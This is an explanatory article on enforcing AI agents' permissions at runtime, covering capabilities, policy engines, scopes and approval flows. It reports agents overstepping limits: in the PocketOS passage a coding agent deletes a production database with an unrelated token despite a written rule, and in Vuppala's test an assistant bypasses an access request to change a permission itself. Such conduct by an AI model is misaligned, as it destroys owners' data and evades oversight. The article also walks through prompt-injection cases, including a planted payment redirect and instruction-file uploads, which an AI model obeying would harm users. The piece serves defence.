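# Runtime enforcement of privileges for AI agents: permissions set in advance, permissions granted during a task, and capability tokens

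## Why must an AI agent's authority be limited outside the model?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model proposes. This software lets the agent use tools such as email, files, databases and bank payments. Runtime enforcement of privileges means checking each action, while the agent works, against rules the model cannot change. Many of the ideas come from operating-system research of the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had to deal with programs that held more authority than the people using them. Language models make this problem worse because they receive instructions and data through the same channel, as text, so anyone who can get text into an agent's input has some chance of steering it.

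### From proposal to action

At each step the surrounding software, or runtime, sends the model text containing the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model returns more text. If that text contains a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments, the runtime runs the operation, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes this as a plan–act–observe loop. The model has no direct access to outside systems such as a bank or mail server. Its tool call is only a proposal until the runtime executes it with credentials that the outside system accepts.

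Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a 120-euro electricity invoice. The electricity company is already a saved payee at the user's bank. The agent searches the mailbox for the invoice and opens several messages, including one from a stranger that contains a line instructing the reader to send the 120 euros to a different account. Planting text in material an agent reads, so that the model follows it as an instruction, is called prompt injection. If the model follows the stranger's line, the resulting tool call differs from the right one only in the account number. The amount is correct, the credentials are valid, and the user did ask for a payment.

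Email is one of many places to plant such text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers designed 41 attack scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The scenarios place injections in code comments, configuration files, product reviews and advertisements. In one scenario, the planted text causes an email-sorting agent to mark a contract deadline as read, so the user misses it.

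*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) traces the weakness to a missing authorisation step. Conventional security separates choosing an action from authorising it, but agents commonly merge the two because their credentials often stay valid for a whole session. This is ambient authority, permission that covers everything a program does because of the identity it runs under, without being named in the request. An injected instruction therefore faces no separate authorisation check and only has to redirect an agent that already has permission.

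### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) apply to this gap. One is least privilege, which means that a program should hold only the authority its current task needs. To handle the invoice, the agent needs authority only to read mail and make one payment of 120 euros to the electricity company. It should not have authority to send mail, add payees or pay anyone else.

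Complete mediation requires the system to check authority for every access to every object. Without it, an agent can easily get around least privilege. For example, a narrow payment permission does little to limit an agent that can also run arbitrary commands and read a file containing the bank's access key. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

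A policy engine decides whether to allow each tool call an agent proposes, and an enforcement point, which every call must pass through, carries out the decision. AgentCap, a research system that Suresh and Gao built, has both components, and its policy engine also considers where a payee's account number came from. If the number appeared only in untrusted content, such as the body of an email, the engine refuses the payment. If the number also appears in the user's request or in another source that the policy marks as trusted, the call passes this check. The check works even if nobody recognises the email as an attack, but only if the policy is written correctly. Suresh and Gao concede that their system cannot compensate for a wrongly trusted source or a rule that allows too much.

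### Hardy's compiler

Well-written programs can misuse authority too. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the operating-system architect Norm Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true, from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about language use to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user who had come across that name supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the license and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

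Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in SYSX either, because the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output in it. A special check for (SYSX)BILL leaves the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its own authority and that of the user who had started it. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and the idea did not obviously extend to the system's other kinds of authority besides file access.

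Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two parties and no way to specify whose authority it was using for a given write. He called it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for their own purpose.

Hardy's remedy is to represent permissions as capabilities instead of access-control lists. An access-control list, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, is a list of those who may have access to some object. A capability is an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may use the object it names. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats access-control lists as the rows and capabilities as the columns of a grid with a row for each resource and a column for each agent. Both record the same permissions, but they differ in what a request must contain. With a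 list, the program sends a name and the system looks up whether that program may use the thing named, whereas a capability both identifies the file and authorises the write. Hardy's compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and would receive another from each user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

A tighter list would not have fully solved the problem. Hardy leaves this as an exercise for the reader, with a hint that the statistics file needs protection too. Suppose the lists let the compiler write to (SYSX)STAT and to nothing else in the directory. The billing records are now safe, but a user can still name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and destroy the statistics. Similarly, in the invoice example, if the bank's list allows the agent to pay both the electricity company and the landlord, a planted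 email can still divert the 120 euros to the landlord.

Capabilities work less well for agents than for the compiler. The compiler's code determined which write was for the company and which was for the user, but the compiler had no way to pass that information to the operating system. A language model has no such fixed code, so an agent holding separate capabilities for the electricity company and the landlord may present the wrong one after reading a planted email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a news site, adds in its report on the NCSC's post that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems too strong for capabilities, since even a confused model cannot present a capability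 it never received. But an agent's capabilities still have to be few and narrow, because the model cannot be relied on to choose well among them.

### The Meta support bot

Attackers exploited such a deputy on a large scale in the spring of 2026. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported on 1 June that someone had briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, after instructions for the attack began circulating on Telegram. In a video posted there, the attacker apparently used a VPN to seem near the target's home town, requested a password reset and opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant. The attacker then told the bot to link the account to a new email address. The bot sent a one-time code to that address, which allowed the attacker to reset the password.

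The attackers misused the bot's power to add an email address to an existing account and send a reset code there. Meta had given it that power to help locked-out users back into their accounts. The attackers could ask the bot directly, so they did not need to hide text in a document. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about language models, thought the episode hardly qualified as a prompt injection and blamed the decision to give a support bot the means to take over an account in one step.

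Meta's explanation also places the fault outside the model. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, quotes a breach notice from the company saying that the tool "functioned as intended". According to the notice, a bug in a separate code path stopped the system from verifying that the address supplied matched the one on file, so it sent password reset links to strangers. The video and the notice differ over the mechanics, but in both, the reset went ahead before any software outside the conversation had established the decisive fact of who owned the email address. The hackers said that their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, as one would expect of a check that does not depend on the chatbot's judgement.

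Meta notified 20,225 people. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta considers this an upper bound, since some of the requests may have come from the accounts' real owners. It also reports that the attacks ran from about 17 April until Meta discovered them on 31 May. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a higher New York Times count of about 34,000 affected users, of whom roughly 20,000 had their accounts compromised. Meta has disabled the chatbot and removed the faulty code path, and it plans to fix the email check before bringing the tool back.

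### A standard that prompts cannot meet

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a demanding test for any system meant to control agents. Even if an attacker dictates everything the model outputs, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. They also require that a stolen credential be useless away from the software that received it, and that the agent leave an attributable audit trail. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area, so their comparisons should be treated with caution, but the test does not depend on that product and applies equally to it.

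One way to test the payment controls in the invoice example is to imagine that an attacker replaces the model and types the tool calls by hand. The controls pass if the worst the attacker can do is pay the electricity company its 120 euros. The test doesn't assess whether the delegated authority is too broad, so a system that allows payments of up to 5,000 euros to anyone also passes if it enforces that limit. A rule that specifies the payee and amount but doesn't limit the number of payments lets the attacker pay the same invoice five times.

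Instructions in the prompt cannot pass this test, which assumes that the attacker controls the model's output. A developer may write "pay only saved payees" at the top of the prompt, but that sentence can affect the bank only through the output. A well-trained model may rarely follow planted text, but nobody has shown how to ensure that it never does. The NCSC observes that detecting injections, marking data as data and training models to put instructions first are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently have one. In the NCSC's words, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view of instruction hierarchies, a training method that gives trusted instructions more weight.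 They reduce the risk without eliminating it, and researchers have evaluated them mostly on static models rather than on deployed agents.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, suggest an impossibility argument: an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the norms to prevent this will also block legitimate flows.

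Part of this dilemma remains at the enforcement point. A rule that allows payments only to saved payees will block a payment to the electricity company's new account when the company really has changed banks. But an attacker cannot get around the rule by rewriting the email, and the user can see the refusal and deal with it. Prompt-level defences are still useful because they reduce the number of bad proposals that reach the enforcement point, and they may be the only protection left when a harmful call falls within the delegated authority.

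### When authority is decided, and how it is represented

A designer has to make two choices that are easy to confuse. The first is when someone decides on the agent's authority, before the task or during it. The second is how the system represents that decision, either as an entry it looks up under the agent's identity or as a token the agent presents. All four combinations are possible in the invoice example, so advance permissions don't have to be stored in lists and temporary ones don't have to be tokens.

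| | Looked up by identity | Carried in a token |
|---|---|---|
| **Decided before the task** | The user puts the electricity company on the agent's list at the bank, with a limit of 120 euros. The bank consults the list when the payment request arrives. | The user issues a signed token for one payment of 120 euros to the electricity company. The agent holds it from the start. |
| **Decided during the task** | The agent starts without payment rights. It proposes the payment, the user approves, and the bank adds an entry to the agent's list that lapses after ten minutes. | The agent starts without payment rights. It proposes the payment, and the policy engine checks the call and issues a signed token for it. |

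AgentCap belongs in the lower right cell. Its sample banking policy limits a payment token to one call within thirty seconds. Hardy's compiler would have used capabilities from both cells on the right, a lasting one for the statistics file and a fresh one from the user for each debugging file.

The planted email fails in all four cells as long as the permission names the correct payee. A user who approves a payment without checking the account number loses that protection. Someone who sets permissions before the task does so before the agent has read anything hostile, but has to guess what the task will need. Someone who decides during the task can consider the exact call, but the request comes from an agent that may already have been misled. How a permission is represented affects practical matters such as how to cancel it and what a thief gains by copying a token.

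Not every system that uses tokens belongs in the right-hand column. *CAPMAS* (2026) distinguishes identity-based tokens, which establish who holds them, from capability-based tokens, which encode what they permit. If the agent presents an identity token, the bank still has to look up what that identity may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against a related mistake with OpenID Connect, a standard for logging users in. A valid login proves who the user is, but the agent may still go beyond what she asked for. A stolen token is less useful if it works only with a secret key, but the key does not prove that the model chose the payment for an authorised purpose.

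## How are an agent's permissions set before it starts?

A user can limit an agent in advance at several levels. For the invoice task, the user could choose which tools the agent sees, what its accounts at the bank and the mail provider may do, which files and internet hosts its process can reach, or which payee and amount a payment may name. The coarser controls are quick to set up and often come with the product. Finer ones fit the task better, but somebody has to write them, and a mistake may block the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that developers tend to choose coarse controls, giving an agent many tools and broad credentials at the outset, because its flexibility makes it useful.

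### From tool lists to single arguments

The coarsest control is the list of tools that the runtime describes to the model. An invoice agent might get only `read_mail` and `send_payment`. The runtime should also refuse calls to unlisted tools, since a model can still generate them. But the list doesn't limit how the agent uses a listed tool, so the agent could still use `send_payment` to pay a stranger. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three agent toolkits (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and reports in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that, by default, they control which tools the model gets but don't authorise each call again once its arguments are known.

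The service an agent uses enforces account roles and OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on her account without giving it her password. The service issues the application a token, and the token's scopes name the groups of operations it permits. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent may read data and run analyses, a data-pipeline agent may read, write and export, and only a human administrator may change the configuration. Because the service checks the scopes itself, they apply however the agent reaches it.

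The service also decides how finely to divide its operations into scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 methods behind Gmail's 10 scopes and 247 behind Slack's 84. Slack's standard permission to send messages typically covers every user in the workspace. A payment scope that broad would let the invoice agent pay anyone.

A sandbox limits the agent's process instead of its accounts. The operating system blocks the process from opening files outside certain directories, running programs that are not on a list or connecting to unapproved hosts. Sandboxes matter most for coding agents, which have few but powerful tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tests its permission system, CapScope, on a coding agent with four tools: read a file, write a file, edit a file and run a shell command. The shell command can do most of what the other three tools do and much more,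 so removing one of those three achieves little. For the invoice, a sandbox could block every host except the bank and the mail server. It could not block a wrong payment while allowing the right one, because both go to the bank.

Developers often also write limits into a project's instruction file. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, Soldani (2026) treats these instructions as advisory and calls only permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation "enforced". He places managed policy above these, which an organisation sets centrally and a user cannot unset.

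### How a set of rules reaches a decision

The most fine-grained permissions are rules about the individual arguments of a tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) defines a small language for writing them. Each rule specifies a tool, whether to allow or forbid calls to it, conditions on the call's arguments and a fallback for calls the rule blocks. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. The fallback can stop the agent, involve the user or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

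A policy for the invoice might look like this in a lightly simplified version of Progent's notation, with names standing in for account numbers:

```
1  allow   read_mail     when { true }
2  allow   send_payment  when { payee == "ELECTRICITY" and amount == 120 }
3  forbid  send_payment  when { not (payee in ["ELECTRICITY", "LANDLORD"]) }
           fallback: return "unknown payee"
4  forbid  send_payment  when { payee == "ELECTRICITY" and 120 < amount }
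           fallback: ask the user
```

When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It checks the call's arguments against each rule in order and stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

| Proposed call | Deciding rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity company 120 euros | 2 | The payment goes ahead |
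| Pay the stranger's account 120 euros | 3 | Refused, with an error message |
| Pay the electricity company 135 euros | 4 | The user decides |
| Pay the landlord 120 euros | None | Refused by default |
| Send an email | None | Refused by default |

Progent implements a question to the user as the fallback of a forbid rule, not as a separate "ask" effect, so asking takes precedence over allowing. If two forbid rules match, the first one reached determines the fallback, so a policy author who wants a flat refusal to take precedence over a question must place the refusal rule above the rule that asks.

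Progent would block a payment to a stranger even without rule 3. The rule becomes useful if someone later adds a loose rule allowing any payment under 200 euros. The 120-euro payment to the stranger would satisfy the new rule, but Progent would reach rule 3 first and block it.

Organisations usually want some rules to hold for every task. Progent lets them write these rules as a generic policy, which it checks first. It checks the task's own policy only when no generic rule matches, so the task policy cannot override anything the generic policy explicitly prohibits or permits. The drawback is that if a company allows the agent to read all mail, the task policy cannot limit it to messages from the electricity company. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows a call outside the set that the generic policy allows, but under their own algorithm, a call that no generic rule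 matches passes to the task policy, which may allow it.

Progent also evaluates its conditions on one call at a time, so the policy above does not limit repeat payments. AgentCap's policy language can count calls. The sample banking grant from Suresh and Gao also requires the agent to hold a valid permission to read the account balance before it can get permission to pay. That grant checks the provenance of the recipient but not of the amount, so a policy author who copied it for the invoice would need another way to fix the sum at 120 euros.

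### Who writes the policy

For their benchmark tests, Suresh and Gao wrote one policy by hand for each domain, such as banking or travel, using the tool descriptions and the users' tasks. They froze the policies before the runs began. Writing a policy takes some skill, and Zhu and colleagues note that people who configure their own agents often give up on the details and grant full access. A policy for a whole domain is also looser than one for a single task, because it has to allow every kind of payment a user may legitimately want.

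In Progent, a language model writes the first policy for each task, based on the user's request and the list of available tools. It writes the rules in JSON Schema, a common format for describing structured data, which current models can produce without special training. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. When Shi and colleagues kept this first policy fixed for the whole run, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 2.5% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions. The policy can only be as precise as the request. For example, "Pay the electricity bill" doesn't specify an amount or an account, so the model has to guess them or leave them open.

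In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Noyan proposes setting an agent's permissions using three sources. A ceiling for each job role sets the most an agent in that role may hold. A classifier then reads the task and picks the permissions it needs, and company policy lists combinations that no agent may hold together. The ceiling and the policy should limit the damage if the classifier guesses wrong. Noyan has not yet tested whether the design stops attacks. The work so far is a dataset of 600 synthetic office tasks, each labelled with the minimum it needs from a list of 15 permissions. Checking those labels against the role ceilings initially found 46 violations, and revising both the dataset and the company policy reduced that to 3. The check is useful for finding mistakes in a policy, and Noyan claims no more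 than that.

### The smallest sufficient set of scopes

Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of scopes as an optimisation problem, so that neither a person nor a model has to judge what "least" means. Their system, MiniScope, first works out how a service's scopes relate. If scope B permits every method that scope A permits, MiniScope treats B as broader and places it above A in a hierarchy. Scope names do not reliably show these relationships. In Microsoft's Outlook, `Mail.Read` looks like a narrower version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, but the published lists of methods do not support this.

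The agent then submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. One could pick the narrowest scope for each call and combine the results, but many calls are available through several unrelated scopes (24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods are), and the combination may then be larger than necessary. MiniScope instead solves an integer linear program. Let x(v) be 1 if the agent receives scope v and 0 if it does not:

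```
minimise     Σ cost(v) · x(v)     over all scopes v
subject to   Σ x(v) ≥ 1           for each planned call, summed over
                                  the scopes v that permit that call
             x(v) is 0 or 1
```

The constraint requires at least one selected scope for each planned call. A scope's weight is the number of methods it permits, although a developer can use a different measure.

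Using the number of permitted methods as the cost can give an agent a dangerous permission it doesn't need. Suppose a plan needs to list events and read settings. One scope permits both and also lets the agent delete events, for a total of three methods. Two other scopes each permit one of the needed calls and one harmless read, for a total of four. The program chooses the first scope because it permits fewer methods, so the agent can now delete events. Most people would prefer the pair. Neither option includes all the methods in the other, and removing a scope from either would block a needed call, so asking for "the minimum" doesn't determine which to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) makes a related criticism, that MiniScope leaves such choices to its cost model without discussing whether the optimum is unique. Giving deletion a high cost would fix this example,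 but someone would then have to decide what each method should cost.

Even so, the solver did much better than language models at the same job. Zhu and colleagues generated synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave five models the plan and the list of scopes, and told them to choose the least privilege. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Most of the commercial models' errors granted too much privilege. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more methods than the solver's, while those of Qwen 3, one of the open models, permitted more than twice as many. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time.

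Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail, but it requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods included ones for changing and deleting mail. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that similarly covered more than it needed to.

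MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may not be the smallest set for the user's task. If an email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope's solver finds the narrowest scope that permits deletion. MiniScope then prompts the user to approve the new scope, and she has to notice that something is wrong. If the harmful call falls within a scope she has already granted, she gets no prompt.

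### Testing a policy before use

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests permissions by removing them. It studies the instruction files that coding agents read in a software project, such as AGENTS.md, because an attacker who can edit one can add a request for extra access. In the paper's running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the project's instruction file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside host first.

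A language model translates the file into separate permissions. The upload needs permission to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the host. Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox with all three permissions, then once more for each permission with only that one removed. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload. Aletheia reports a permission as unnecessary if the resulting code passes the functional tests both with and without it, and if removing it reduced the agent's access. The last condition is needed because permissions overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent may still read the whole directory.

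Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the test set and 3 of 85 benign ones. On the benign files, a test took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. All the tests used the same renaming task and the same model. Renaming needs so little access that almost any request to read credentials or contact a host is unnecessary, which probably makes the detection rate higher than it would be on varied work. If the task involved publishing an archive, the test would have to distinguish a necessary upload from an unnecessary one.

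The *Aletheia* paper gives an example in which testing permissions one at a time does not find the smallest set an agent needs. The agent has two editing tools, either of which can do the rename. The test reports each as unnecessary because removing it leaves the other, but an agent with neither cannot finish. A failed run also doesn't prove that a permission was necessary, since the agent may have planned badly.

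*SkillScope* (2026) applies a similar test to skills, which are packaged instructions that users install to teach an agent a procedure. It removes or neutralises a suspect action, rather than a permission, and checks whether the task can still proceed. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills in circulation, just under 10%, took actions beyond what their tasks needed.

A static analyser can find other mistakes without running anything. AgentCap includes one, which reads the policy and works out which permissions an agent can hold at the same time. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 possible pairs, found six that the policy prohibited and confirmed that no permitted combination gave an agent both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It also found that an agent could never obtain `delete_customer`, because one rule required the agent to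 hold certain other permissions first and another rule excluded that combination. AgentCap blocks whatever it cannot authorise, so without the analysis nobody would have noticed the fault until they tried to delete a customer's record.

Suresh and Gao corrected a similar fault in their banking policy. The analyser then classified all 55 pairs of its 11 permissions and confirmed that an agent could complete all six workflows they had declared. The analysis covers only whole permissions, so it doesn't detect when a policy author forgets to protect a particular argument or to label a field as untrusted. Suresh and Gao suggest extending it to catch both.

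### What planted text cannot change

Deciding early protects the policy from attackers, because whoever writes it works from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has opened any mail. The stranger's message can later change what the model proposes, but not the policy or the code that applies it, so the attacker can use only the calls the policy already allows.

These methods all depend on the policy's inputs containing no text from an attacker. Progent assumes that the user's request is benign. MiniScope treats the user's instructions as trusted, but not everything in the prompt, because people paste in web pages and customer messages. If a user pastes a hostile email into a request, a model that writes a policy from that request may add the attacker's payee to the rules. Coding agents face the same danger from the instruction files that Aletheia tests, because they read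 those files before starting work. CapScope avoids this danger by setting the maximum authority for the whole task before the model has access to any repository text or tool output.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for attacks, because Progent's policy-writing model takes them as input and an outside company may have written them. Zhu and colleagues cite an attack called ToolHijacker, which alters descriptions to divert an agent's calls to tools the attacker controls. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy. If the rules are in a file that its shell tool can overwrite, planted text can get the agent to change them.

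### The PocketOS deletion

How well a permission set in advance protects a system depends on how well its limits fit the work. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The details below come mostly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, as reported in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

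The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the token also carried authority over the provider's whole programming interface, including the power to delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. It also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume, and the newest remaining copy was three months old. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

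There was no attacker and no planted text. The project had written safety rules, and when Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted one that prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the quotation suggests that the rule was in its prompt. As Soldani's distinction would predict, the instruction did not stop the agent from running a destructive command.

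A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided. So would a sandbox that hid the unrelated file or blocked connections to Railway. A shorter tool list would probably not have helped, since a coding agent generally needs a shell and can use it to call a hosting provider. Crane blames Cursor and, more heavily, Railway, and has himself been criticised on social media. He believed he had created a token with narrow permissions. A policy that recorded the token's intended use, rather than what the service would accept it for, would have contained the same mistake.

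### When the policy is too tight

A policy can also block legitimate actions. These false denials get less attention because they destroy nothing. Under the policy above, the user can still approve a 135-euro electricity bill, but if the company has changed banks, rule 3 blocks the payment outright. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations should count false denials alongside prevented attacks, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do this.

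Policies written by models seem particularly likely to be too narrow. When Suresh and Gao compared Progent with their own system, they found that Progent's generated policies often restricted arguments to values the model had anticipated from the request, and so blocked legitimate calls with other values. Suresh and Gao had an interest in this result because their system is a rival, but Progent's own running example shows how the problem arises. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The request establishes only that the agent must find that email, so the first policy permits only a search for it. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. If the first policy stays fixed, the agent can't carry out that task.

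A looser first policy would have let the agent finish, but the policy's author would have had to guess what Alice would ask for. A policy loose enough to cover most guesses would also allow much of what an attacker might want. The alternative is to extend the agent's permissions after it reads the email, but then the request for more authority may come from Alice or from someone who has planted text in her message.

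## How does an agent gain or lose permissions while it runs?

The agent that read Alice's email needed a permission nobody had anticipated. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) regard this as normal in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, because new sub-goals appear as an agent works and no user can list every permission beforehand. Of the 21 production systems they surveyed in April 2026, 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations at runtime.

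### A payment above the limit

Suppose the electricity invoice comes to 135 euros, above the preset limit of 120. When the agent proposes the payment, the enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the bank and waits for the user's approval.

The runtime then turns the held call into a pending request. It copies the account number and amount from the call itself and shows them to the user outside the agent's conversation, along with the limit the payment would exceed. The user checks the account number and amount against the invoice and approves. The policy engine issues a grant for one payment of 135 euros to that account, and the grant expires after ten minutes if the agent doesn't use it. The agent proposes the payment again, the engine checks it again in full, and the bank carries it out. This uses up the grant, so a second identical call would fail.

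*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) automates most of this sequence. A monitor made of ordinary code checks every call. It allows calls that existing permissions cover, and denies and logs calls that break a rule. If a call only lacks a permission, a separate language model judges whether the user's task needs it. If the model approves, the monitor receives a new permission limited to the task and checks the call again. The second check is useful because a call can contain the wrong account number even when the task does need a payment.

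Some refusals should stay final, such as the refusal to pay the stranger. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, lets the operator set a limit on the agent's permissions before a task starts, and a user's approval cannot extend them past that limit.

If the bank makes the payment but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again may pay twice. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an access-request system that recognises an identical retry and returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Agent libOS has a stricter runtime, which treats a one-time approval as used once the call may have reached the outside service, and does not repeat the call by itself. This is safer for payments unless the bank detects duplicates.

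### What a grant must specify

The grant for the 135-euro payment specifies the action, the account, the amount, a time limit and the number of uses. As with a preset rule, a misled agent could pay the stranger if the grant didn't specify the account, or pay the same bill repeatedly if it didn't limit the number of uses. Without a time limit, an unused grant would still be valid next month, when the agent might open another planted email.

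A grant should also name the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Vuppala describes a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to view a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the log shows only that account, and nobody can later tell who requested or approved the access. His design records the agent, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. Recording her name also lets the system check again before it opens the dashboard to her, and pause the request for review if she has moved to other work since she asked.

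The user has to decide how long her answer should last. Approving one call is least risky, but she has to answer again for the next bill. A grant for the whole session avoids this, but an attacker can exploit it through any text the agent reads later in the session. A permanent grant also covers tasks she has not yet thought of, and she may forget that she gave it. Wang and colleagues warn that "always allow" clicks and session-wide grants only widen an agent's authority. They found no production system with a principled way to both widen and narrow it.

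In ToolFence, once the reviewer has approved a type of call, the monitor can allow more calls of that type within the same task, up to a budget, without another review. The monitor still checks each call's arguments, and the approval does not carry over to later tasks. An agent paying a folder of bills could need one review instead of one per payment, with the monitor checking that each account number comes from the bills.

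### Tying the approval to the call

An approval that leaves out the arguments is easy to abuse. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post by a company that sells login software, warns that an agent could get approval for something harmless and use it for something else. A misled agent might ask "May I pay the electricity bill?" and then submit a stranger's account number after the user agrees. WorkOS recommends storing a hash of the arguments with the approval. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes, so the enforcement point can recompute it when the call arrives and refuse the call if the hashes differ.

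A call's effect can change after approval even if its arguments stay the same. If the call names the payee as "ELECTRICITY" and someone edits the saved account number after the user approves, the hash still matches but the money goes to the new account. Agent libOS therefore rechecks the actor, the resource, the arguments and the state of the target when it resumes the call. In Vuppala's design, the service that changes Emily's access reads the approved details from the stored request and ignores anything the agent sends.

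The agent must also be unable to approve its own requests. When Vuppala's team tested an assistant that could file access requests, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to and there was no attack. An agent that does this would probably also approve its own request if it had access to the approval control.

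For high-risk requests, Vuppala wants proof that the agent cannot supply, such as a biometric check or a passkey (a secret key on the user's device that the user unlocks). A separate service holds the credential for changing access, and the agent never sees it. A passkey shows that someone was present, but not that they read the details of the request, such as an account number. Researchers have also found ways to bypass approval systems, so an approval should not be the only limit on a dangerous action.

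### Asking an MCP server for more scope

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and a client on the agent's side calls them, usually with an OAuth token if the server restricts access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the standard's July revision, describes what should happen when the token lacks a scope. The server refuses the call and names the scopes it needs. A bank's server might answer the 135-euro payment like this, with an invented scope name:

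```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="payments:above_limit",
                  error_description="Payments above 120 euros
                                     need an additional scope"
```

The client adds these scopes to the ones it has already requested and requests a new token covering them all from the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The authorization server can involve the user at this point. The client then retries the payment with the new token, and after a few failures it treats the refusal as permanent. A client acting for a user should attempt this "step-up", while one acting on its own behalf may give up instead. The server that refused the payment should request all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't see several consent screens for one payment.

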